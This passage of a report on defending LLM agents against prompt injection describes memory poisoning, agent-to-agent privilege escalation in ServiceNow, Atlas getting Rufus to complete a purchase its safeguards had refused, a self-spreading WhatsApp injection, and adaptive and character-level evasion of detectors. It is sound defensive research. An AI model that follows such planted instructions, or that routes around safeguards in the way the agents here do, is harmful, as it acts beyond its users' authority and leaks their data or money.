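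These attacks might be easier against an almost empty memory than against one with months of genuine notes. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested this on five memory systems by filling them with harmless conversations before the attack. The attacker's text still entered the memory more than 95% of the time in four systems, and less than half the time in the fifth, Mem0. But the planted text had less effect on later tasks in every system, because the agent's memory searches could return genuine notes instead.

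Adding a history changed the results most in Letta. Without a history, the planted text had affected later tasks more widely in Letta than in any other system. With one, it reached no later tasks in Letta but still reached some in the other four systems. A full memory therefore gives some protection, but a developer can't rely on it, because an attacker may be able to write a note that competes better with the existing memories. *MemoryDojo* also found that the attack made the agent worse at recalling its genuine history in three of the systems.

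Planted instructions can also keep working after an agent has moved on to other tasks. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) planted rules that made agents leak private information in response to a particular kind of request, then gave the agents up to five harmless tasks before making that request. In several setups, the attack still succeeded at a high rate after all five.

Developers could add a second check when the agent writes or reads a note, but *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) suggests that such a check would miss most malicious notes worded as descriptions. The researchers designed an attack called GhostWriter that used both commands and descriptions. When they asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection, it detected 85% of the commands but only 6% of the descriptions. It tended to judge notes by whether they used authoritative language.

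A descriptive note could do a lot of harm in the shop. If the agent's memory lists a customer as exempt from refund approval, the agent may act on that even though nothing instructed it to. Such a note is hard for a guardrail to distinguish from the thousands of true statements that a useful memory contains.

By contrast, a standard injection from AgentDojo almost always failed against most of the memory agents in the same study. The agents seldom retrieved it, and it was not written to take effect in a later session. The exceptions were MemoryOS, where it worked 1% to 22% of the time, and ExpeL, at 92%. ExpeL learns from records of past tasks, and it almost always followed the injection's commanding tone. Testing a memory system with injections written for a single session can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

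A semantic cache, which stores earlier questions' embeddings with their answers, raises a similar problem. When a new question is close enough to an old one, the software returns the stored answer without calling the model, which saves time and money. If an injection distorts one answer and customers share the cache, everyone who asks something similar may get the distorted version.

Checking the new question wouldn't help, because the person asking it is innocent. The guardrail would have to inspect the stored answer before it is saved or returned. That could catch a suspicious link, but it would probably miss a wrong returns address or a false statement of the shop's refund policy unless the guardrail had the correct information to compare it with.

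### One agent's output as another agent's instruction

When one agent asks another for help, the second agent receives a request from inside the company's own system. ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage IT requests, offers agents that can find and recruit one another this way. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that AppOmni, a security company, had shown how an outsider's text could exploit this.

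Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, set up a user who could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. This user put an injection in a ticket's description. An administrator then started an agent that normally read and categorised tickets. The injection led that agent to call a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them.

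ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The access rules also worked as designed and stopped the attacker from opening the restricted ticket. But the agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task, and the software did not factor in who had written the text they were following. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user an administrator's role and to send data out by email.

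A kind of router chose the second agent. When an agent couldn't finish its task, the router looked for the most suitable of the other available agents. By default, agents published to the same channel joined the same team and could discover one another. The router worked correctly on a task that came from the injection.

ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended and updated its documentation without changing the product. AppOmni sells a tool for monitoring such agents, which gives it an interest in publicising the risk. Still, AppOmni published the settings and steps of its test and acknowledged that customers could prevent the attack by changing their configuration, for example by requiring a person to approve sensitive actions.

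A second check on the message between the agents would help if it also had the administrator's original request. Copying a restricted record has little to do with categorising a ticket, so a guardrail that compares actions with the task might flag it. A check that received only the first agent's message would have much less evidence, because messages between agents are supposed to contain instructions and finding one isn't suspicious. If the administrator had instead asked an agent to update several related tickets, the malicious copy might have looked like part of the task.

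Agents from different companies can create the same problem. In August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity presented an experiment with Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that they got Atlas to put a tablet in the shopping basket of a signed-in Amazon account, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from buying the tablet. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did.

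The message to Rufus was an ordinary request, sent from the customer's own account, to buy what was in the basket. It contained no injection, so a semantic guardrail at Amazon would have had nothing unusual to detect. Only a check that had a record of OpenAI's safeguards just refusing the purchase, or one that required the customer's direct confirmation, could have distinguished it from a purchase the customer wanted.

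Zenity also showed how an injection might spread from one user to others. The researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, and hidden text on the web page made it message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account, inviting them to sign up too. A recipient who asked a similar agent to sign up would expose their own contacts to the same attack. Gulf News does not report how often the attack succeeded or how far it could spread. Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened Atlas's protections.

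An LLM that supervises the exchanges between agents can itself be injected, because it also reads the attacker's text. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler (2025) warned that designs with such a supervisor remain vulnerable to injections that pass through several stages. An attacker can try to write text that the first model repeats and the supervisor then obeys. LlamaFirewall's guard model never receives raw tool results, but it does read the agent's stated reasoning, which may repeat part of the injection.

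## How well do guardrails hold against attackers who adapt to them?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks chosen and tuned for each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported success rates close to zero.

Four of the 12 defences were detectors: Protect AI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard, and Model Armor, a commercial Google product whose workings aren't public. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 cases from AgentDojo's office, travel and Slack applications. An automated search wrote and revised the injected text for each case, with a limit of 800 attempts.

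| Guardrail | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Legitimate tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

An adaptive attack counts as successful here if the search found at least one working text for the case. The 94% for Prompt Guard is therefore the share of cases in which the search succeeded, not the share of malicious emails that would work. But the search rarely needed many attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median for solved cases was between 21 and 46 attempts, depending on the guardrail, compared with 13 without one.

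PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its legitimate tasks, down from 74%. Protect AI's classifier reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. Prompt Guard had almost no effect on legitimate tasks, but it also did little to hinder the attacker. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more resistant detectors would remain as resistant if developers tuned them to keep false alarms at an acceptable level.

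The results for GPT-5 Mini show how misleading a static test can be. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against this model, even without a guardrail, yet the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. (Protect AI's rate of 81% doesn't mean that the classifier helped the attacker. The researchers left some attack goals out of its score, and the search varies from run to run.)

Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful. Some presented the attacker's action as an office procedure that had to come before the user's task. A detector with access only to the text can't determine whether the company really has such a procedure, and flagging every text like this would also flag genuine procedures. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of guardrails, but they give no separate figures for those combinations.

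### What the attacker could see

After each attempt, the search received the detector's verdict and confidence score, along with the agent's response. Someone who emails the online shop gets much less information. They might find out only days later whether a refund arrived, and the shop might notice 30 strange emails about orders that never existed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately made the conditions favourable to the attacker. They followed the usual assumption in computer security that the attacker knows how the system works, and they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard that would be.

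Attackers can also practise in private. Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are free to download, so an attacker who guesses which one the shop uses can run it and see the score for every attempt. Model Armor can't be downloaded, but an attacker could presumably pay for access. The agent is harder to copy because the attacker has to guess its model and instructions. However, the shop's agent is more predictable than a personal assistant because it always handles tickets.

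Earlier results suggest that attacks succeed more often when the attacker has more access to the guardrail. In the AutoDojo experiments, where attackers got more limited feedback, 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard, compared with 49% to 71% in the table above. The agents ran on different models and the attacks had different goals, so feedback explains only part of the gap. RerouteGuard, the guardrail for routers, also did worse once the attacker could see its internals.

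### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo cases and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. The organisers didn't tell them whether a defence was in place, so they couldn't target a particular detector.

The participants and the automated search attacked the same 29 combinations of case, model and defence. For each combination, at least one of the hundreds of participants succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of the combinations. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of those three succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

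The relevant figure depends on who can reach the system. A single attacker would find it hard to match the best participant, but a shop with a public email address can be attacked by anyone, and it loses money if any of them succeeds.

Most individual submissions failed. Against Prompt Guard, the share that worked ranged from 1.0% to 23.8%, depending on the model behind it. Low rates can still add up to a high risk, because if each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

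1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against one version of GPT-5 Mini behind Prompt Guard. At that rate, 100 attempts would have a 73% chance of at least one success. This is only a rough estimate, because some participants were much more skilled than others and people learned from their failures.

The rates per submission are a poor measure of how much a guardrail helps. For five of the six models tested with Prompt Guard, submissions succeeded more often with the guardrail than without it. The filter itself is unlikely to have caused this. More likely, different people tried the two versions, and the prizes distorted the count. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest working text in each challenge, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

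Nasr and colleagues write that participants beat every challenge, but their tables show a success rate of 0.0% for a few challenges, including GPT-5 behind Protect AI's classifier. Both can be true only if successes were rare enough for the rate to round to 0.0%.

### Attacks on DataSentinel and MELON

The DataSentinel detector checks whether a text stops a deliberately gullible model from repeating a secret key. Nasr and colleagues trained another model to write attacks on it, and gave that model the section of the DataSentinel paper that explains the method. The application was supposed to do one of two tasks, detecting spam or judging whether a text is positive or negative, and the attacker wanted it to do the other. The attacks evaded the detector in every case, and the application did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it did with no defence.

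The published example presents the attacker's task as the application's own, with some terms redefined. The vulnerable detection model presumably registers no competing instruction, so it repeats the key. DataSentinel was already known to be weaker when the attacker's task matched the application's, and the new attack makes two different tasks look the same.

MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent proposes a similar tool call. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON, because some texts happened to cause the harmful call only in the normal run. When the search was given a full description of MELON, it soon found texts whose instructions depended on the agent's current task, and the success rate rose to 95%. The rate was 89% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% with GPT-5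 Mini.

MELON assumes that a hijacked agent largely ignores the user's request. This is true of most static attacks because their writers had no reason to avoid it, but an attacker who has read the paper does. The extended version of MELON, which uses many neutral prompts, might not help much either, since an attacker can write an instruction that depends on the user's real task, regardless of the neutral prompts.

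Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted content, such as AgentDojo's tool filter and IPIGuard. Against these defences, the attack would have failed in most cases, however well the search adapted the attack text.

### Characters that a guardrail and a model read differently

An attacker can also keep the instruction but change how it is written. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six guardrails with altered versions of 476 known prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. The researchers used 12 ways of changing characters, such as replacing letters with lookalikes or hiding text in invisible characters, and eight ways of changing words, such as substituting synonyms. Some of the researchers work for Mindgard, an AI security company.

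These are the shares of prompt injections that five of the guardrails labelled harmless:

| Guardrail | Original text | Character changes (average) | Word changes (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 0.9% | 88.0% | 14.8% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 95.2% |
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard, first version | 0.2% | 70.4% | 2.8% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 15.9% | 20.3% | 67.9% |

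The sixth guardrail, from Nvidia, detects only jailbreaks, and character changes got 72.5% of those past it.

The guardrails rank very differently depending on whether attackers change characters or words. Version 2 of Protect AI's classifier held up best against character changes, and only the two methods that hide text in emoji or invisible characters often got past it. But changing words got about two-thirds of attacks past it. Prompt Guard did better against word changes than character changes.

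The first column matters when comparing products. Azure Prompt Shield's 72.0% looks similar to Prompt Guard's 70.4%, but Azure's product missed about 41% of the attacks before anyone altered them, while Prompt Guard missed almost none. Character changes therefore did much more damage to Prompt Guard. (The comparison is approximate, because the percentages in the first column fit a larger set of 650 attacks.)

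Prompt Guard's low miss rate for word changes is weak evidence of robustness, because a classifier that flags most text is likely to flag an attack even after a few words change. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that what appears to be the same version flagged 84% and 89% of harmless texts on two benchmarks.

Character changes exploit a representation gap, which is a difference in how a guardrail and the model behind it interpret the same characters. A small classifier may split an oddly written word into rare tokens that its training never connected with attacks. A large model can often still recognize the word because it was trained on far more text, including plenty of strange spelling. Hackett and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in training data and in design, such as a limit on how much text the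 guardrail can take in. If a guardrail processes only the beginning of a long email, the rest may reach the agent unchecked.

A developer can partly fix this weakness by normalising the text (converting it to a standard form) before the guardrail checks it. Ordinary code can delete invisible characters, turn extra-wide letters into normal ones and replace lookalikes with the letters they imitate. Hackett and colleagues didn't test how much this would help, but it should undo several of their character changes.

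Other changes are harder to reverse. Some attackers write digits in place of letters, but the shop can't turn every digit back into a letter because its emails are full of order numbers. Removing accents would misspell customers' names, and some languages use invisible characters legitimately. Normalising also leaves synonyms unchanged.

The agent has to receive the normalised text too, or normalising can widen the gap between what the guardrail can read and what the agent can read. If the shop deletes invisible characters from the guardrail's copy of an email but gives the agent the original, the guardrail cannot find an instruction hidden in those characters, while the agent may still be able to read it.

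Hackett and colleagues measured only how often attacks evaded the guardrails. Text hidden in emoji got through 100% of the time, but that helps an attacker only if the agent can decode the text and follows it. Changes that confuse a classifier may also confuse some agents. The researchers checked whether altered attacks still worked, but acknowledge that this needs more rigorous measurement.

The study also offers some evidence about attackers who cannot see a guardrail's scores. Azure Prompt Shield returns only a verdict, so Hackett and colleagues used the scores from Protect AI's open classifier to guide their word changes, then tried the results on Azure's product. For prompt injections, this increased evasion with seven of the eight methods, by up to about 10 percentage points. An open guardrail can therefore help an attacker get past a closed one, though Azure's product already missed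 more than 60% of the altered attacks without that help.

### Evading the detector while controlling the agent

An attacker needs a text that gets past the guardrail and also works on the agent. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, optimised for both goals at once. They tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark. They had full access to the defences and to the two small models that ran the agents. More than half of the attacks succeeded against each defence.

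Protect AI's classifier caught 61% of the original attacks. After the attacks were optimised, it caught 1% of those aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at the other. A detector that prompted Vicuna-7B, an older open model, to look for injections caught 34% of the original attacks and none of the optimised ones.

Zhan and colleagues also tested a filter that blocks text a language model finds very improbable. It caught 65% of the attack strings optimised without regard to the filter, but only 1% of those optimised to evade it, which read more like normal language.

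The agent running on Llama 3 8B followed 9% of the original attacks without a defence. With a defence in place, adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time. Optimising the attack therefore changed the success rate more than any of the defences did. However, Zhan and colleagues tested each defence separately and didn't measure false alarms, and both models are small and old.

Jia and colleagues studied Attention Tracker, a detector that measures how far a model's attention shifts from the developer's instruction to something in the data. It had a perfect score on the common overall measure on both of their benchmarks, meaning that it always rated attacks as more suspicious than harmless texts. But it missed 69% of static attacks on the harder benchmark.

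A guardrail with a perfect overall score can still miss attacks if its threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose harmless texts have suspicion scores between 0.1 and 0.2, and attacks have scores between 0.3 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.25 would separate them perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss most of the attacks. Developers have to set the threshold before they see the attacks, so they can't be sure of choosing one that works.

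Most adaptive attacks then evaded the detector. On the easier benchmark, where it had missed no static attacks, it missed between 66% and 96% of the adaptive ones, depending on how much of the text the attacker could change. On the harder benchmark it missed all of them. Every text that evaded the detector also got the model to do the attacker's task, so these are also the attack success rates. The attacker again had full access, this time to a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and the samples were small (50 cases from one benchmark and 25 from the other).

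### Newer models and guardrails

Results from small open models may not carry over to the models that companies use. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested agents without guardrails on 80 AgentDojo cases. Their best attack succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4.7% against GPT-5.

The second figure is not directly comparable with the 75% that Nasr and colleagues report for an undefended GPT-5 Mini, because the two studies tested different models and measured success differently. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts and counted a case as soon as one worked. Hofer and colleagues used a much shorter search and averaged over repeated trials, most of which failed. They also ran the whole attack four times from the beginning, and at least one run succeeded against GPT-5 in 30%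 of the cases, which is a closer comparison with the 75%.

They also tested strings of near-gibberish optimised on Qwen3-4B on other models. Larger Qwen models followed them 22% to 36% of the time, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less than 2% of the time. Hofer and colleagues cite a similar result from a large public competition in 2026, where 95 attacks that worked on Qwen failed on every closed model. The methods of Zhan and Jia and their colleagues need access to a model's internals, so they are a smaller threat to an agent that runs on a closed model.

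Attacks in ordinary language need no such access, and they worked better even on Qwen3-4B. Against that model, claiming authority and demanding that the agent drop its current task was often enough. Such demands mostly failed against GPT-5. The texts that worked on GPT-5 looked like a normal part of the task, such as payment details on a bill or a step that had to come first.

As models learn to ignore blatant attacks, the attacks that still work are the ones with the fewest signs for a detector to find. A guardrail can therefore keep catching a large share of attack texts while stopping fewer and fewer of the attacks that would have succeeded.

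Some attacks on GPT-5 also failed because it requested more details from the user before acting. An agent that handles tickets overnight may lose this protection because no user is there to answer.

The success of an attack also depends on the model used to write it. When Hofer and colleagues wrote attacks with the weaker GPT-5 Mini instead of GPT-5, texts designed for many tasks succeeded against GPT-5 0.4% of the time, down from 4.7%. Better models may therefore improve attacks as well as defences.

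Some developers of newer guardrails test them against adaptive attacks. *SelfGrader* (2026) presents a guardrail aimed mainly at jailbreaks and reports that it performed steadily against several adaptive attacks, including some that used feedback from the guardrail. The result is encouraging, but the developers ran the test themselves, and jailbreaks are often easier to recognise than an injected refund request.

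Some evaluations still rely on scores from fixed test sets. Munirathinam describes PromptSentinel-X, a 2026 classifier with 98.49% accuracy and a 0.5% false positive rate. The test used 465 texts from a single collection of attacks, so it gives little idea of how well the classifier would detect attacks from someone who can see its verdicts.

The adaptive studies gave attackers different amounts of access and counted success in different ways, so their percentages can't be used to rank the defences:

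| Test | What the attacker could see | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, four detectors | The detector's score and verdict, and the agent's response | A harmful action in at least one of up to 800 attempts | 71% to 94% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Nasr and colleagues, competition | The agent's reasoning and tool calls | A harmful action caused by at least one participant | All 29 combinations |
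| Hackett and colleagues, character changes | Azure's verdict, and the other guardrails' scores | The guardrail labels the altered injection harmless | 20% to 88% on average |
| Zhan and colleagues | Everything, including the models' internals | The agent calls the attacker's tools | More than 50% against each defence |
| Jia and colleagues, Attention Tracker | Everything, including the model's internals | The detector misses the attack | 66% to 100% |
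| Hofer and colleagues, no guardrail | The agent's response and tool calls | A harmful action, averaged over repeated trials | 45.2% on Qwen3-4B, 4.7% on GPT-5 |

### What if most attackers are unsophisticated?

Developers of guardrails can reply that few real attackers run an automated search or enter competitions, and that most probably copy attacks they found online. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, and point out that detectors are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

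Researchers or competition entrants wrote the attacks in these experiments, so the results don't show how common skilled attackers are. The static results do give some idea of how guardrails handle copied attacks, because AgentDojo's standard attack is public and anyone can reuse it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to zero and Protect AI's classifier halved it, while Prompt Guard and Model Armor made little difference. With GPT-5 Mini, the attack failed even without a guardrail. A guardrail therefore helps against copied attacks only if it detects them and they would otherwise succeed.

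Attackers may also need little skill of their own, because an LLM did most of the work in the automated searches and a working text can be passed on. How well the text works in another application depends on the target. Hofer and colleagues optimised texts on office, banking and Slack tasks, then tried them on travel tasks. The texts lost little of their effect on Qwen3-4B, but their success rate on GPT-5 fell to zero. Copying should therefore work best between similar applications that run on the same model. A shop that uses the same email agent as thousands of other shops is more exposed than one with a custom agent.

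Skilled attackers may cause most of the losses even if they are rare. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 injected emails a year, of which 990 are crude and 10 are adapted to its guardrail. The guardrail blocks 95% of the crude emails and 20% of the adapted ones. Of those that get through, the agent obeys 1% of the crude emails and half of the adapted ones. Each crude email it obeys costs the shop £20, and each adapted one costs £500.

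| | Successful crude attacks | Successful adapted attacks | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 9.9 | 5 | £2,698 |
| Guardrail | 0.5 | 4 | £2,010 |

In this invented example, the guardrail prevents 70% of the successful attacks but only about 25% of the loss. A shop that faced only crude attacks would do much better. In the example, a £20 limit on refunds alone would reduce the loss to £298.

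## Could a better detector close the gap?

Better training has already produced much better detectors than those of 2024. But a detector must also leave harmless text alone, and it must judge requests whose legitimacy may depend on facts outside the text. It usually has far less computing power than the model it protects.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a company's software reads 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 contain attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are real.

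In general, if π is the share of documents that contain attacks, d the share of attacks the detector catches, and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |

Catching more attacks barely changes this. If a detector caught all 100 attacks at a 1% false positive rate, 99% of its alarms would still be false. An employee who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 336 hours to check them all.

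False alarms make up a smaller share of all alarms where attacks are more common. The online shop receives about 5 attacks among 5,000 genuine emails a day. With a 0.1% false positive rate, it would get about five true alarms and five false ones. An employee could easily check ten alarms a day, so a detector that accurate would be worth having.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, tested this on about 24,000 texts. They set each detector's threshold to produce a chosen false positive rate, then measured the share of attacks the detector caught. They also trained their own detectors, called PromptShield, in several sizes.

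| Detector | 1% false positives | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard, under its earlier name | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

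(The smaller PromptShield scores zero in the last column because no usable threshold met the target.)

Meta had reported that the first Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. On these texts it caught 12.8%.

The larger PromptShield is a big improvement, and at a 1% false positive rate it almost exactly matches the detector in the example above. At 0.05%, it would raise about 500 false alarms over the million documents, and about 9% of its alarms would be real, but it would catch only 48 of the 100 attacks.

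More training data helped only up to a point. Going from 1,000 examples to 20,000 raised detection at the 1% rate from 62.0% to 94.8%. At the 0.05% rate, 5,000 examples did slightly better than 20,000.

These results probably overstate how well all the detectors perform, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test data, as they acknowledge. They also built many of the training and test attacks from the same four templates, with different linking phrases, which favours PromptShield.

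### Harmless text that detectors block

False positive rates also depend on which harmless texts the testers choose. The NotInject test from *InjecGuard* has 339 harmless sentences, each with one to three words typical of attacks. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged over 99% of them, version 2 of Protect AI's classifier flagged 43%, and PIGuard flagged 13%.

PIGuard's developers found which words biased the classifier by testing an early version on every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing those words and retrained the classifier from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, while the share of attacks caught on other tests rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. At least for this kind of error, developers can reduce false alarms without missing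 more attacks.

Newer guardrails do even better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, while the worst competing model, Granite, flagged 10.62% of the sentences with three trigger words. But a guardrail that misses most injections can also score well. In the *InjecGuard* tests, Meta's Llama Guard 3, which is meant to detect harmful content, flagged one of the 339 sentences but caught only 28% of the attacks.

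Commercial products vary just as much. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared three unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. It turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting and used the same underlying model on each platform. These are the shares of prompts that the input filters blocked:

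| Platform | 1,000 harmless prompts | 123 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 91% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 92% |

In Unit 42's tests, Platform 3 blocked 131 harmless prompts, including 95 maths questions, and caught only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2. So a vendor can sometimes remove most false alarms while missing only a few more attacks. But Unit 42 finished the tests before 10 March 2025, and these products may have changed since. The tests also used jailbreaks, not injections hidden in documents.

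The trade-off returns when the texts are harder to classify. The guardrail *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) went through six rounds of added training data and one change of training objective. Changes that improved the detection of disguised harmful requests tended to worsen the treatment of disguised harmless ones, and vice versa. Ordinary traffic causes fewer false alarms than tests designed to measure over-blocking. Depending on the version, *PGuard* (2026), which filters harmful content, blocked an average of 6.12% to 15.35% of harmless queries in two such tests, but 3.69% to 5.05% of harmless text queries from real traffic.

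### Text unlike the training data

An agent's guardrail mostly checks tool results, such as database records and confirmation messages, which look very different from chat. False alarms on this text made the agent fail many of its tasks in the original AgentDojo tests.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this for 15 detectors. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks without an LLM or attacker, so all 339 results were certain to be harmless. A task counted as blocked if the detector flagged any of its results. Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and also used BIPIA, an older collection of injections in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

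The first two columns below use each detector's default threshold, and the other three use a threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
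| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave the highest possible suspicion score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. This helps explain why agents completed so few legitimate tasks behind PIGuard in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. It also means PIGuard's perfect record against AgentDojo's static attacks depended on a threshold that flags a lot of harmless text.

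PIGuard, the best detector on BIPIA, was almost useless on AgentDojo at the same false positive rate. Liu traced this to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Training on those attacks didn't help PIGuard detect them inside tool results, where it caught 52.1% of them, compared with 55.8% of the attacks that weren't in its training data.

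*PIDS-Bench* (2026) changed the format of prompts, for example by wrapping them in the kind of code that tools return, and found that this mainly increased false positives. *PIShield* (2025), which presents a competing detector, reports extremely high false positive rates for DataSentinel and Attention Tracker on long documents.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested the general problem with 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. He trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations and evaluated them in two ways. The usual method took training and test texts from the same datasets. The stricter one left a whole dataset out of training and used it for testing.

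With the usual method, where the datasets were familiar, the classifier scored a random attack higher than a random harmless text 99.6% of the time. With the stricter method, where the datasets were unfamiliar, this fell to 91.2%. The number of wrongly ranked pairs therefore rose from about 4 in 1,000 to about 88.

Part of the reason is that six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a classifier could get the right answer by recognising which dataset a text came from. When Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the source dataset, it was right 96.6% of the time. He also tried standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, but none closed the gap.

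A developer can reply that a guardrail only has to work in one application. The shop could train a detector on its own emails and tool results, so that fewer of the detector's inputs would be unfamiliar. The results for Horizon-Labs support this approach. Its developers trained it on text that resembled an agent's inputs, and Liu searched its training data and found no overlap with the benchmarks. Its false positive rates were also fairly similar on the two agent benchmarks, so a developer may be able to predict them before deployment.

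Attacks are harder to predict because the attacker chooses them. Horizon-Labs missed 62% of the attacks in BIPIA. Liu used only static attacks and chose his thresholds on the test data, so he treats his detection rates as upper bounds.

### Authority is not in the text

Suppose the shop's assistant reads an email that asks for a full refund on an order. The request is a legitimate instruction if the refunds manager wrote the email, but it may be an attack if a stranger did. A detector that receives only the words must give the same verdict in both cases.

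If a share q of the emails with exactly this wording are attacks, the detector's error rate on them can't be lower than

min(q, 1 − q)

If 97 emails come from the manager and three from strangers, the detector can allow all 100 and miss three attacks, or block all 100 and stop 97 legitimate requests. More training would give a better estimate of q, but it wouldn't separate the three emails from the rest.

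Most attacks differ in wording from legitimate messages, and a static attack usually contains other clues. But an attacker who adapts can remove many of these clues, for example by imitating a routine office procedure.

The problem is much smaller where instructions never belong. On τ-bench, Liu placed the attacks in product names. A genuine product name doesn't tell an assistant what to do, so a detector can treat any instruction there as suspicious without knowing who wrote it. This may be one reason Horizon-Labs caught all the attacks. Attacks are much harder to detect in the shop's inbox because nearly every email asks for something.

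The developer could give the detector the sender's address as well as the text. That would help with the refunds manager, provided the software had verified the address. It wouldn't help much with customers, who are strangers, as attackers are, but may be entitled to a refund.

### Giving the detector the user's task

Some guardrails also compare a text with what the user asked for. Liu tested this by giving two language models the user's request and one tool result, and asking them whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested.

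At a 1% false positive rate, the two models caught 57.4% and 55.3% of the attacks on AgentDojo, and 54.3% and 78.3% on τ-bench. Horizon-Labs, which had no information about the task, did better on both benchmarks. Another detector, Sheltron, got worse when Liu added the user's goal to its input. The share of AgentDojo attacks it caught fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and the share of harmless results it flagged at its default threshold rose from 10.6% to 26.0%.

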